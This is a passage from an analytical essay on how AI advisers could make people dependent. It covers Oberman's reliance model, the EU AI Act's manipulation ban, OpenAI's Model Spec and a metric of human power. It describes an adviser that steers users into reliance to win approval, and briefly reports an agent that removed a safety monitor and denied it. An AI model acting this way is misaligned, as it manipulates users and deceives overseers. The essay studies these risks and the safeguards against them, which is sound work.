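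Suppose a harm rule forbids any message that lowers the person's guaranteed value by more than two percentage points. The first message lowers it by one point and each later one by slightly less, so the adviser never breaks the rule. After 64 messages, the guaranteed value has fallen from 1 to 0.53. A reviewer who read only the last message would find a slightly flattering answer that had almost no effect. Checking each message's recommendation would not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway.

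A stricter limit per message would be impractical. To keep reliance below 0.2 over 1,000 messages, a rule would have to forbid any message that raised it by more than about 0.02 percentage points. No test could detect so small an effect, and a friendly greeting might exceed the limit. A limit on the total increase works better. If a rule forbade the adviser to raise reliance more than 0.2 above its starting level, the adviser would have to stop after 22 messages. But someone would have to keep comparing reliance with that starting level, which is much harder than reviewing messages one at a time.

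The result depends heavily on how far ahead the adviser looks. With a discount factor below about 0.91, the first reliance-building message never gains the adviser more than it loses, so the adviser always gives plain answers. At 0.99, the adviser builds reliance for 229 messages, until reliance reaches about 0.9. The same AI with the same wish for approval can thus be safe in short conversations and gain great power over people in long ones. This can happen even if nobody at the company that trained the AI wanted it, though the company chose what to reward and over what period.

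### A cap and a reset

Oberman examines two safeguards. One is a cap that holds reliance below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. With a cap of 0.2, the person in the example can always count on at least 0.8 per round. The cap has to come from outside the relationship, because an adviser could talk her into raising a limit she had set herself. A school could impose one by having pupils do four out of five assignments without AI.

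The adviser would still build reliance up to the cap. Even a low cap may protect people less than it seems to if some choices cannot be undone. In another of Oberman's examples, the person starts in a situation worth 1 per round, and a hostile adviser tries to move her to one that is worth nothing and that she cannot leave. If she follows just 5% of its messages, she has a better than even chance of ending up there within 14 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, she loses about half of the value she would have had without the adviser.

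The other safeguard is a reset, which wipes the adviser's memory at regular intervals and, in the model, returns reliance to zero. If sessions are short enough, this removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In a session of 15 rounds, the first reliance-building message would gain the adviser 0.097 before the reset, less than the 0.1 it gives up by sending the message, so it doesn't send it. In a session of 16 rounds the gain would be 0.102, so the adviser sends that one message, which raises reliance to just 1%. By the same arithmetic, it would send 27 such messages in a 50-round session and bring reliance to about 24%.

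Wiping the adviser's memory in a reset may not reduce people's reliance on it, because that reliance is their own habit. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants reported being more willing to take its advice with each session, even when the chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next. Giving it a memory did not make their willingness rise significantly faster. If that is typical, people would return after a reset about as reliant as before, and the adviser could still benefit from having made them reliant.

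A developer could target the incentive by scoring each session separately during training, so that the AI earned nothing for approval in later sessions. This conflicts somewhat with the idea of asking users again some weeks later about advice on personal decisions. Delayed ratings catch regret, but they also reward an adviser for reliance it has built in the meantime. Asking how the decision turned out, rather than what users think of the assistant, would reduce that reward.

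Neither a cap nor a reset undoes steering that has already happened. Someone who sold her house on bad advice does not get it back when the adviser's memory is reset. Both also make a good adviser less useful. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and a person alone is right 70% of the time. Full reliance would make her right 90% of the time, but capping her reliance at 0.2 would hold her to 74%. Resets erase what the adviser has learned about her, which can be valuable. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial in which people whose chatbot had their personal details later reported higher wellbeing than those whose chatbot did not.

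### Losing the skill to do without

Oberman also points out that people get worse at what they stop doing, and thinks that neither safeguard addresses this. The driver who no longer navigates could throw her phone away, but she would still be unable to find her way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes this loss of skill as an underappreciated form of misalignment, in which an AI built to give immediate help undermines what people can do later.

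*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loss with an adviser that wants nothing. In the model, people hand over more tasks when the AI does them better, and their skill grows with practice and decays when they hand tasks over. There are two stable outcomes, in which people either regain full skill and stop using the AI or hand everything over and lose their skill entirely. Small differences at the start can decide which one happens. A better AI makes the second outcome more likely, and people's results can improve for a while before falling below what they would have been without any AI.

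Capping the share of tasks people hand to the AI does help in this model. Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply that people who keep enough tasks for themselves become better than the AI and then hand over less. With their illustrative settings, where the AI has half the maximum skill, handing over less than a third of the tasks is enough. If the AI has 90% of the maximum skill, the limit drops to about 5%. A cap that preserves people's skill against a very good AI would therefore forbid most of the help that makes the AI worth having.

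### Three assumptions

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature, and some of his other assumptions are simple too. For example, he assumes that approval rises with reliance, which is the adviser's only reason to build it. With a discount factor of 0.95, reliance would never be worth building if each unit added half a point of approval instead of one.

The evidence for this link is mixed. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as they became readier to take its advice, which fits the assumption. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People whose chatbots acted like a friend found them less engaging over time, but they became sadder about ending the conversations,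 and more interested in AI companionship than people whose chatbots were cold and formal. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Similarly, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found that a group of 114 people rated themselves as more dependent on AI after more than a year, while their good and bad feelings about it faded.

An adviser trained on ratings may therefore gain less from people's reliance than Oberman assumes, but one trained to keep people coming back would gain from it even if they had stopped enjoying the conversations. Oberman's model is a better fit for companies that reward use than for companies that reward approval.

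Oberman's second assumption is that the person either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a plan of her own. This leaves out the driver who hears an odd instruction, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Oberman shows that someone who reasons this way can guarantee at least as much as the model allows, so the model may overstate her loss. The difference disappears at full reliance, when none of her own plans ever takes effect.

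*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI, and consulting it made them more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Many evidently adopted its answers without much thought.

But people can also listen to advice and keep to their own plans. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed it with an AI found their adviser more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with another person found theirs. Yet the people with an AI adviser gave no more and no less than those with a human adviser or none, and their first intention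 strongly predicted their final decision. The AI seems to have adapted to them. When asked outside any conversation how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity every time, but the amounts it suggested to these people averaged about £37. In Oberman's model, by contrast, all the influence runs from the adviser to the person.

The third assumption is that the person's preferences stay the same. Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work, although he recognises that a long relationship can alter what someone wants. His measure works better than the harm formulas when preferences change, because he proves that higher reliance never raises the guaranteed value, and usually lowers it, whichever preferences we use to calculate it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, as a chatbot can. The measure still does not determine whether changing her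 preferences wronged her.

### Measuring the growth rate

The 1% in the example and the assumption that reliance never fades are both invented. If reliance faded by 5% per round, building it would not be worthwhile for the adviser. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

Counting the people who say they followed a chatbot's advice can overstate its effect. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 75.6% of people who had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot about health, careers or relationships said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group that had talked to a chatbot about hobbies. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better estimate of what the personal advice added, though it still depends on self-reports. It also comes from a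 single conversation, so it does not show whether reliance was growing.

Data from programmers cover a longer period. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on its programming tool, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. If this were reliance in Oberman's sense and none of it faded, each session would have closed about 0.04% of the remaining gap to full reliance, far less than the 1% per message in his example. But the tool improved over the same period, and people who disliked it had presumably stopped using it. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less.

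Growth may not be gradual, either. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, a smaller gap than among people who talked to a neutral AI. The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a jump than the steady climb in Oberman's equation.

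A proper estimate would need an experiment lasting months. On a random sample of questions, people would write down what they intended to do before they saw the advice. The researchers would randomly vary the recommendation to see how often it changed the choice. They would also vary how warm and flattering the assistant was, to see which messages build reliance, and then remove the assistant for a few weeks to measure how fast reliance fades. The experiment should include an assistant that only gives plain answers. Oberman assumes that such answers build no reliance, but Akbulut and colleagues saw readiness to take advice rise even though they had not told any chatbot to encourage it. If plain answers build reliance too, removing the adviser's incentive to build it will slow its growth but not stop it.

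### From one person to a society

Oberman presents his model as a formal version of an argument about whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. They expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces that work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer needed to tax. The loss of human influence in one system would spread to the others, since companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could pay for political influence. They think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction, without any AI seeking power.

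In both arguments, each step looks acceptable, but people lose the ability to reverse the combined effect. Oberman's adviser builds reliance to gain approval, and shortening the relationship removes that incentive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the pressure comes instead from competition, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Resetting an assistant's memory would not change that.

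The larger argument is also harder to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* says there is little evidence yet on how such gradual risks develop, especially in individuals.

Even if Oberman's safeguards worked perfectly for each person, they would not protect a society. A cap of 0.2 would leave each user in charge of four-fifths of her choices, but an adviser that served a whole electorate could still direct a fifth of the votes, which is enough to decide most elections. The officials who set and enforced the cap would probably ask the same adviser how high to set it.

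## The European ban on manipulative AI

European law forbids some manipulative AI, but it sets no limit on how far people may rely on an AI adviser. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans several uses of AI. The first two are manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but both bans apply only where the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

### What the article requires

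Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, has four main elements, and a regulator must establish all of them.

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or one that is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
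4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets them, with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

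The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission calls a technique manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. No one has to intend this, so an AI that learned during training to win approval through manipulation, like the model that picked out the few therapy clients who would reward bad advice, could break the ban. But manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count if the provider took suitable precautions.

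The ban can also cover techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so a warning is not a complete defence. This is sensible, because warnings did little to protect people from slanted autocomplete.

For the second and third elements, the European Commission looks for a substantial effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, or on a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. The effect can be on opinions and beliefs as well as actions, and the technique only has to be likely to cause it. To make an informed decision, people need to know the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might affect their behaviour. If the ban had no further conditions, it would cover a good deal of agenda control.

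Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A regulator does not have to show that the AI impaired an informed decision, since these people may be less able to make one. The other conditions still apply, including significant harm. The European Commission's examples are a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor neighbourhoods. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely. People who turn to a chatbot for romance because they cannot find a partner would therefore have to rely on point (a).

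### When harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and wider damage to society may add to it. To judge whether the harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

Regulators can also add up effects over time. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it, as when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Adding up effects is better than limiting each message, because Oberman's adviser could obey such a limit 64 times while it built up reliance. The guidelines mention "unhealthy attachment and dependency" alongside serious harms, so extreme dependence might count as significant harm by itself. But a driver who can no longer find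 her way without her phone, and is happy about it, has probably not suffered significant harm.

Small effects across many people are harder to add up. The number of people affected matters, but the European Commission also wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A slight nudge to every voter seems to fall outside the ban, even if it swings an election.

The ban exempts lawful persuasion, by which the Commission means influence that is open about its aims, gives people accurate and relevant information, and helps them evaluate it. Consent can make even a subliminal technique lawful, as when people knowingly choose an app that uses one to teach them a language.

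The ban also does not cover manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The smokers may suffer some stress and discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh this, so the ban does not apply. The guidelines do not make this exemption depend on whether the smokers agreed to the technique, although other laws may require their consent. The chatbot resembles the kind master because it is allowed to bypass people's judgment as long as it does them good.

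### Autocomplete and the town's planner

The article leads to different results for the secretly slanted writing assistant and the planner that showed a town council only the worst of three good plans.

| Element | Slanted autocomplete | One-sided list of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, because the company chose the slant and hid it | Probably, if the developer built the planner to favour that plan |
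| Distorted behaviour | Doubtful: opinions count, but half a point on a five-point scale may be too small a shift | Yes: the council adopts a plan it would otherwise have rejected |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful: writers don't know how the tool affects them, but their new opinion may never lead to a decision | Yes: the council doesn't know its options |
| Significant harm | No, for a topic such as standardised testing | Depends on the baseline |

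A company would be more likely to break the law if its autocomplete steered people writing about their own illness away from an effective treatment. It could use the same method on essays about fracking without breaking the law. The company has the same power over its users in both cases, but only the steering about illness is likely to lead to an injury.

To judge whether the planner harmed the town, the European Commission would need a baseline, and its examples suggest different ones. It says that an AI could do significant financial harm by charging poorer customers more for the same insurance. Those customers might still be better off than with no insurance, so the comparison must be with a fair price. In the smoking example, it compares the discomfort of quitting with the benefits, which suggests that people who gain overall do not count as harmed. A regulator who followed the insurance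 example could compare the council's plan with the best one and find a large loss, while one who followed the smoking example could conclude that the town had gained.

### The case for a harm threshold

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because the penalties are so large. Under the Act's preamble, advertising and other legitimate commercial practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

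Without the fourth element, a regulator could investigate any advertisement that made people want something without telling them about the alternatives. Companies might respond by removing useful recommendations along with manipulative ones. A harm threshold lets most companies carry on without first deciding where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which researchers have not settled. It also fits how the EU enforces the Act, through its system for unsafe products.

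The "significant harm" threshold narrows the ban but does not make it much clearer, because the Act does not define the term and the Commission leaves it to be judged case by case. A company designing a companion app has to predict both whether regulators would call the app manipulative and how badly it might affect its users.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a lawyers' commentary, warns that the guidelines could seem to permit manipulating users without their noticing, if the aim is to benefit them or improve a service. It also mistakenly reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause harm, which the European Commission explicitly says is not required. But the warning is correct for manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

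Violations are also hard to prove. Anyone with grounds to suspect one may complain to a national authority, but people who have not noticed an influence will not complain about it, and they cannot easily discover it for themselves. The experiment on X could show only that the algorithm had changed opinions on average. If five users in a hundred changed their minds because of the algorithm, nobody could tell which five, so it would be very hard to trace one user's loss back to the algorithm. The article helps somewhat by accepting harm that is only "reasonably likely". An experiment could establish that without identifying a victim, but usually only the company can run it.

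### Enforcement so far

Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and member states had until 2 August that year to choose the authorities that would enforce them. No case under either ban appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public cases doesn't prove that companies are obeying the bans, or that no authority is investigating a company privately.

The enforcement in the news concerns parts of the Act other than the ban on manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of the rules is about security (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*),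 the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. In October, the procedure for imposing these fines was still a draft (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of either manipulation ban, but it added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that the new bans took effect on 2 December and carry the same maximum fines.

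### Rules that do not need a victim

EU consumer law already restricts manipulation without requiring significant harm. A misleading or aggressive sales practice can break the law if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books would probably break this law, even though its readers liked their books. Labelling the books as sponsored might not be a complete defence. According to the European Commission, the Court of Justice has found that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. But consumer law covers buying and selling, so it would not stop an assistant from slanting an essay about the death penalty.

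The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies more widely. Its Article 25 forbids platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Nobody has to prove that a user lost anything. The EU fined X €120 million in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Part of the case concerned X's blue checkmarks, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy one.

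Article 25 of the Digital Services Act restricts one way platforms exercise power, but a platform that gives up deceptive buttons still decides what its users see. The article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. In August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act by classing it as a search engine, so Article 25 may not apply to it.

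Another provision, Article 38, comes closer to limiting power. Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. Users can choose that version without proving that the default feed harmed them. But the company still designs it and can slant it without profiling. The autocomplete experiments, for example, needed no personal data because the assistant had the same instruction for everyone in a group.

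The largest services must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026, four months after its designation, to comply. This duty can cover an effect that is tiny for each voter but large for an electorate, which Article 5 seems to miss. In principle, the duty would require a company to investigate a political tilt in its own algorithm even if nobody had intended or noticed it.

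The company does the assessment itself, although independent auditors review its compliance each year and the Commission can fine it. These checks restrain the company's power only as far as the auditors and the Commission can get the evidence they need. A good test would be whether they can compare two feeds themselves or have to accept the company's comparison.

### Manipulation as a capability

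The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is for the companies that build models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. In the code, the term covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This can include persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception, so an AI that gave only accurate arguments might still pose this risk.

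Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess whether their most advanced models could do this, and to reduce the risk before and after release. They therefore have to examine what a model can do, even if nobody has used it that way. Of all these rules, this one is closest to Pettit's idea that unused power matters. Under Article 5, a regulator can also act before any harm occurs, but only against a system that already uses a manipulative technique.

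The code is weaker as a limit on the companies themselves. It is voluntary, and the European Union acknowledges in its 2026 amendments that such codes have "limited legal effect". Signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify them to the AI Office. A company can also show that outsiders would struggle to use its model for propaganda, yet keep its own ability to rewrite the model's instructions overnight.

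### A ban that depends on consent

The new ban on sexual images has no harm threshold, so the regulator does not have to prove that the person in the picture suffered. It forbids AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks it by offering a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

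Lawmakers still based the ban on harm, explaining in the preamble that such images can cause serious and lasting psychological damage. But harm can justify a rule even if regulators don't have to prove it in each case, just as a driver can break a speed limit without hitting anyone. Because the ban depends on consent, it also gives people control over what others may do with their likeness, which limits power in Pettit's sense.

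Lawmakers could write a ban on hidden influence the same way. It might forbid companies from instructing a general assistant to promote a product or a political position without the user's explicit agreement. The instruction would be the evidence, so nobody would have to measure its effect on any particular user. The ban would cover the secretly slanted autocomplete but not a slant a model picked up by accident in training.

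However, a ban on hidden influence would be harder to keep narrow. The lawmakers defended the new ban as closely tailored, partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and their preamble even lists the body parts. Nobody can list the forms of influence so exactly. Consent is also simpler for a picture, because the person can see what she is agreeing to. Someone who lets an assistant promote a political position to her cannot know which of her opinions it will change, and many users would click "accept" without reading the question.

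## Telling an AI to protect human agency

Lawmakers who want to ban hidden influence have to describe the forms it takes. A developer can avoid listing them by telling its AI what to protect. OpenAI has tried this by adding human agency to the values in the rulebook for its models. The researchers Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried it with a formula that measures people's power, which an AI could then work to increase.

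### Agency as a value

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company published the eighth version, which has five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

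A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes what this involves. If a user has said that she wants to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work for her, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not lecture someone who only wanted help. It should also encourage her to spend time with other people where this fits her goals, and not try to replace them.

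In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether he wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding, because ordering the cake without comment would ignore his earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for having a model ask users what they want rather than decide for them. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. It may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about what she would conclude on reflection as her decision. This is a modest answer to the old dispute about who may speak for people's real interests, since it lets the model raise a doubt but leaves the user to settle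 it.

On flattery and politics, OpenAI asks the model to be objective. It can argue for one side if asked, but not merely because the user would probably like to hear it. The model should also make its assumptions about a user visible and easy to change, so that personalisation does not steer her choices without her noticing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026).

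### Firm limits and defaults

OpenAI assigns each rule to one of five levels. Nothing typed in a conversation can override a root rule. Only OpenAI can vary a system rule, for example to suit the user's age. Developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, can change developer rules. An explicit instruction can override a user rule, and even a hint from the context can override a guideline.

| Subject | What OpenAI wants | Who can override it |
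|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The model cooperates when people with the authority to do so monitor it, correct it or shut it down | Nobody in a conversation |
| Manipulation and civic life | Nobody uses its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic life | Nobody, since OpenAI calls this a red line |
| Flattery and taking sides | The model approaches questions objectively | Users and developers, by asking for a particular perspective |
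| Agency | The model helps people understand, choose and act | Users and developers |
| Side effects | The model gets specific permission before its work puts a serious, unexpected burden on anyone | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |

The red line already appeared in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged. That earlier version also had users' freedom as a general principle, but this mostly meant the freedom to use and customise the tool as they liked. The default of strengthening people's own abilities and the separate root rule on oversight are new. The August 2026 version told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no section on cooperating with the people who order a shutdown. OpenAI has since loosened the rule on side effects by changing it from a root rule to a user rule.

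The firmest rules therefore protect authorised people's control over the AI, while most protections for a user's own agency are defaults that can be switched off. This is sensible, because a rule on agency that nobody could switch off would force a language lesson on a man who only wants to read a menu, overriding the agency it is meant to protect.

This reason does not apply to developers, who can switch off the same defaults for all their users. Users usually cannot see a developer's instructions. OpenAI promises to tell people the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In the 2025 version, it encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it. A company that wanted to slant a writing assistant in secret could therefore override the objectivity default with one instruction, as researchers did in the autocomplete experiments. The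 red line against manipulation might still cover the slant, but only if OpenAI judged it to be manipulation. A default that only the user could switch off would protect her better.

### Easy examples and hard cases

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The October 2025 version contained almost the same sentence, so the statement doesn't show how far the models fall short or whether they have improved. A week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, conduct that the new rule on oversight forbids.

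Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is solid and much like its predecessor. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so nobody can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. The lava cake is a good example, because answering a question takes the user only a second, and being faithful, being careful and supporting his agency are all reasons to ask it.

A harder case would be a student who has said she wants to learn to write but chooses every week to have the model write her essay. Offering her the choice each time respects her decisions, but by the summer she may be unable to write an essay alone. If the model refused or nagged her, it would be replacing her judgment with its own. An example like this would show whether OpenAI cares more about what people choose today or about what they will be able to do later.

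Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI dropped an instruction to "love humanity", which it had treated as guidance on style. He would have given the instruction more authority. A model that loved people might well treat the student more tactfully than one following a rule. But love would not reduce what the model, or the company that trains it, is able to do, just as a kind master's goodwill does not reduce what he is able to do to his slave.

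OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it does not want control of AI concentrated in a few hands, and gives this as a central reason for having a Spec. It has published the text for anyone to copy and is asking the public where they disagree with the new version. This helps, because people can object to a change only if they can see it. But OpenAI writes the Spec, trains the models on it and has revised it seven times since May 2024. Its users had no vote on whether the rule about side effects should stay at the root level. In Pettit's terms, OpenAI is still the doorkeeper, because it decides which options are open, even though it now announces when it changes them.

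### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed giving an AI the goal of increasing people's power and sharing it fairly. They define power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, rather than as power over other people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formulas from conditions that a fair measure should meet.

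The measure starts with a single possible goal, *g*, such as living by the sea. *C* is the person's chance of attaining it, reduced a little for every step she has to wait. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she never can. Otherwise

C(now) = γ × the average of C(next),

where γ is slightly below 1 and the average covers everything that might happen next. The AI predicts what she would do if she had that goal, allowing for her habits and mistakes. It also takes into account how other people, and the AI itself, are likely to behave.

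The next step combines all of her possible goals into one number:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers every goal she might have, and the result is in bits. A person who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals therefore has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which makes reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit, since 1² + 1² = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives zero bits, since 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

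The AI never tries to find out what the person wants. This avoids the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories, because an AI that counts the goals he might have gains nothing just by persuading him to want what it can easily supply.

But the measure also treats every goal alike. Suppose people in a town can choose among eight careers and two colours for their front doors. That makes 16 combinations, or four bits. If an AI abolished seven careers and offered 17 colours, everyone would have slightly more than four bits, as long as they could reliably pick the colour they wanted. Pettit avoids this result by caring most about basic liberties. Heitzig and Potham suggest the AI could weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. That would help with the door colours, but an AI that could influence those likelihoods might again gain by making people want less.

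### Sharing power between people

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found in 2025 that an AI that empowers one person can disempower bystanders. For example, an assistant could give its user more choice every morning by reserving all the free parking spaces near her office, leaving none for anyone else.

Heitzig and Potham deal with this by combining everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least:

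P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now covers people instead of goals, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1 and two neighbours who each have one bit of power, P is 0. If one has two bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.32. No amount of extra power for the first neighbour could bring P back to 0 while the second has none.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have one bit each, the AI can raise P by taking away one person's last choice if the other two end up with more than two bits each. With ξ = 3, no gain to seven others can make up for the loss, but a large enough gain to eight can. Protecting each person's last choice against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20. Whoever sets ξ therefore decides how many others must benefit before the AI may leave someone with no choice.

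The final measure, *L*, covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Here *t* counts the steps from now, and E is the average over the ways events might turn out. γᵣ gives less weight to later steps, η penalises periods in which people have little power, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The AI favours actions that lead to a higher *L*, but does not always take the one that scores best. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised the measure might damage those aspects.

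Heitzig and Potham did not investigate power over others, meaning people's ability to affect what other people can attain. Their measure is based on what someone will be able to do given how everybody is likely to behave, so a slave with a reliably kind master could score as high as a free person. So could people who can do almost anything with the AI's help and almost nothing without it. Oberman's guaranteed value would fall in that case because it assumes the worst possible advice.

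Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could bring the two measures closer by making the AI assume that at any time there is a small chance it will start acting at random, or even working to reduce people's power. The AI would then have a reason to make sure people could cope without it.

### How such an AI would behave

In the simple situations that Heitzig and Potham analyse, much of the AI's behaviour is what one would want from an assistant. It sometimes asks for confirmation, because a person who gives the wrong order by mistake does not get what she meant. Suppose she makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, her score for attaining her goal is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the score rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because confirming takes time and she may make a mistake while doing it. The AI therefore asks once and then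 obeys. OpenAI wants its models to handle the lava cake in the same way, but the formula also gives the number of times to ask in harder cases, if someone can estimate the rate of mistakes.

The AI also makes binding commitments about what it will do, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. This is the most attractive result for anyone worried about domination, since a commitment the AI cannot break removes some of its power to interfere.

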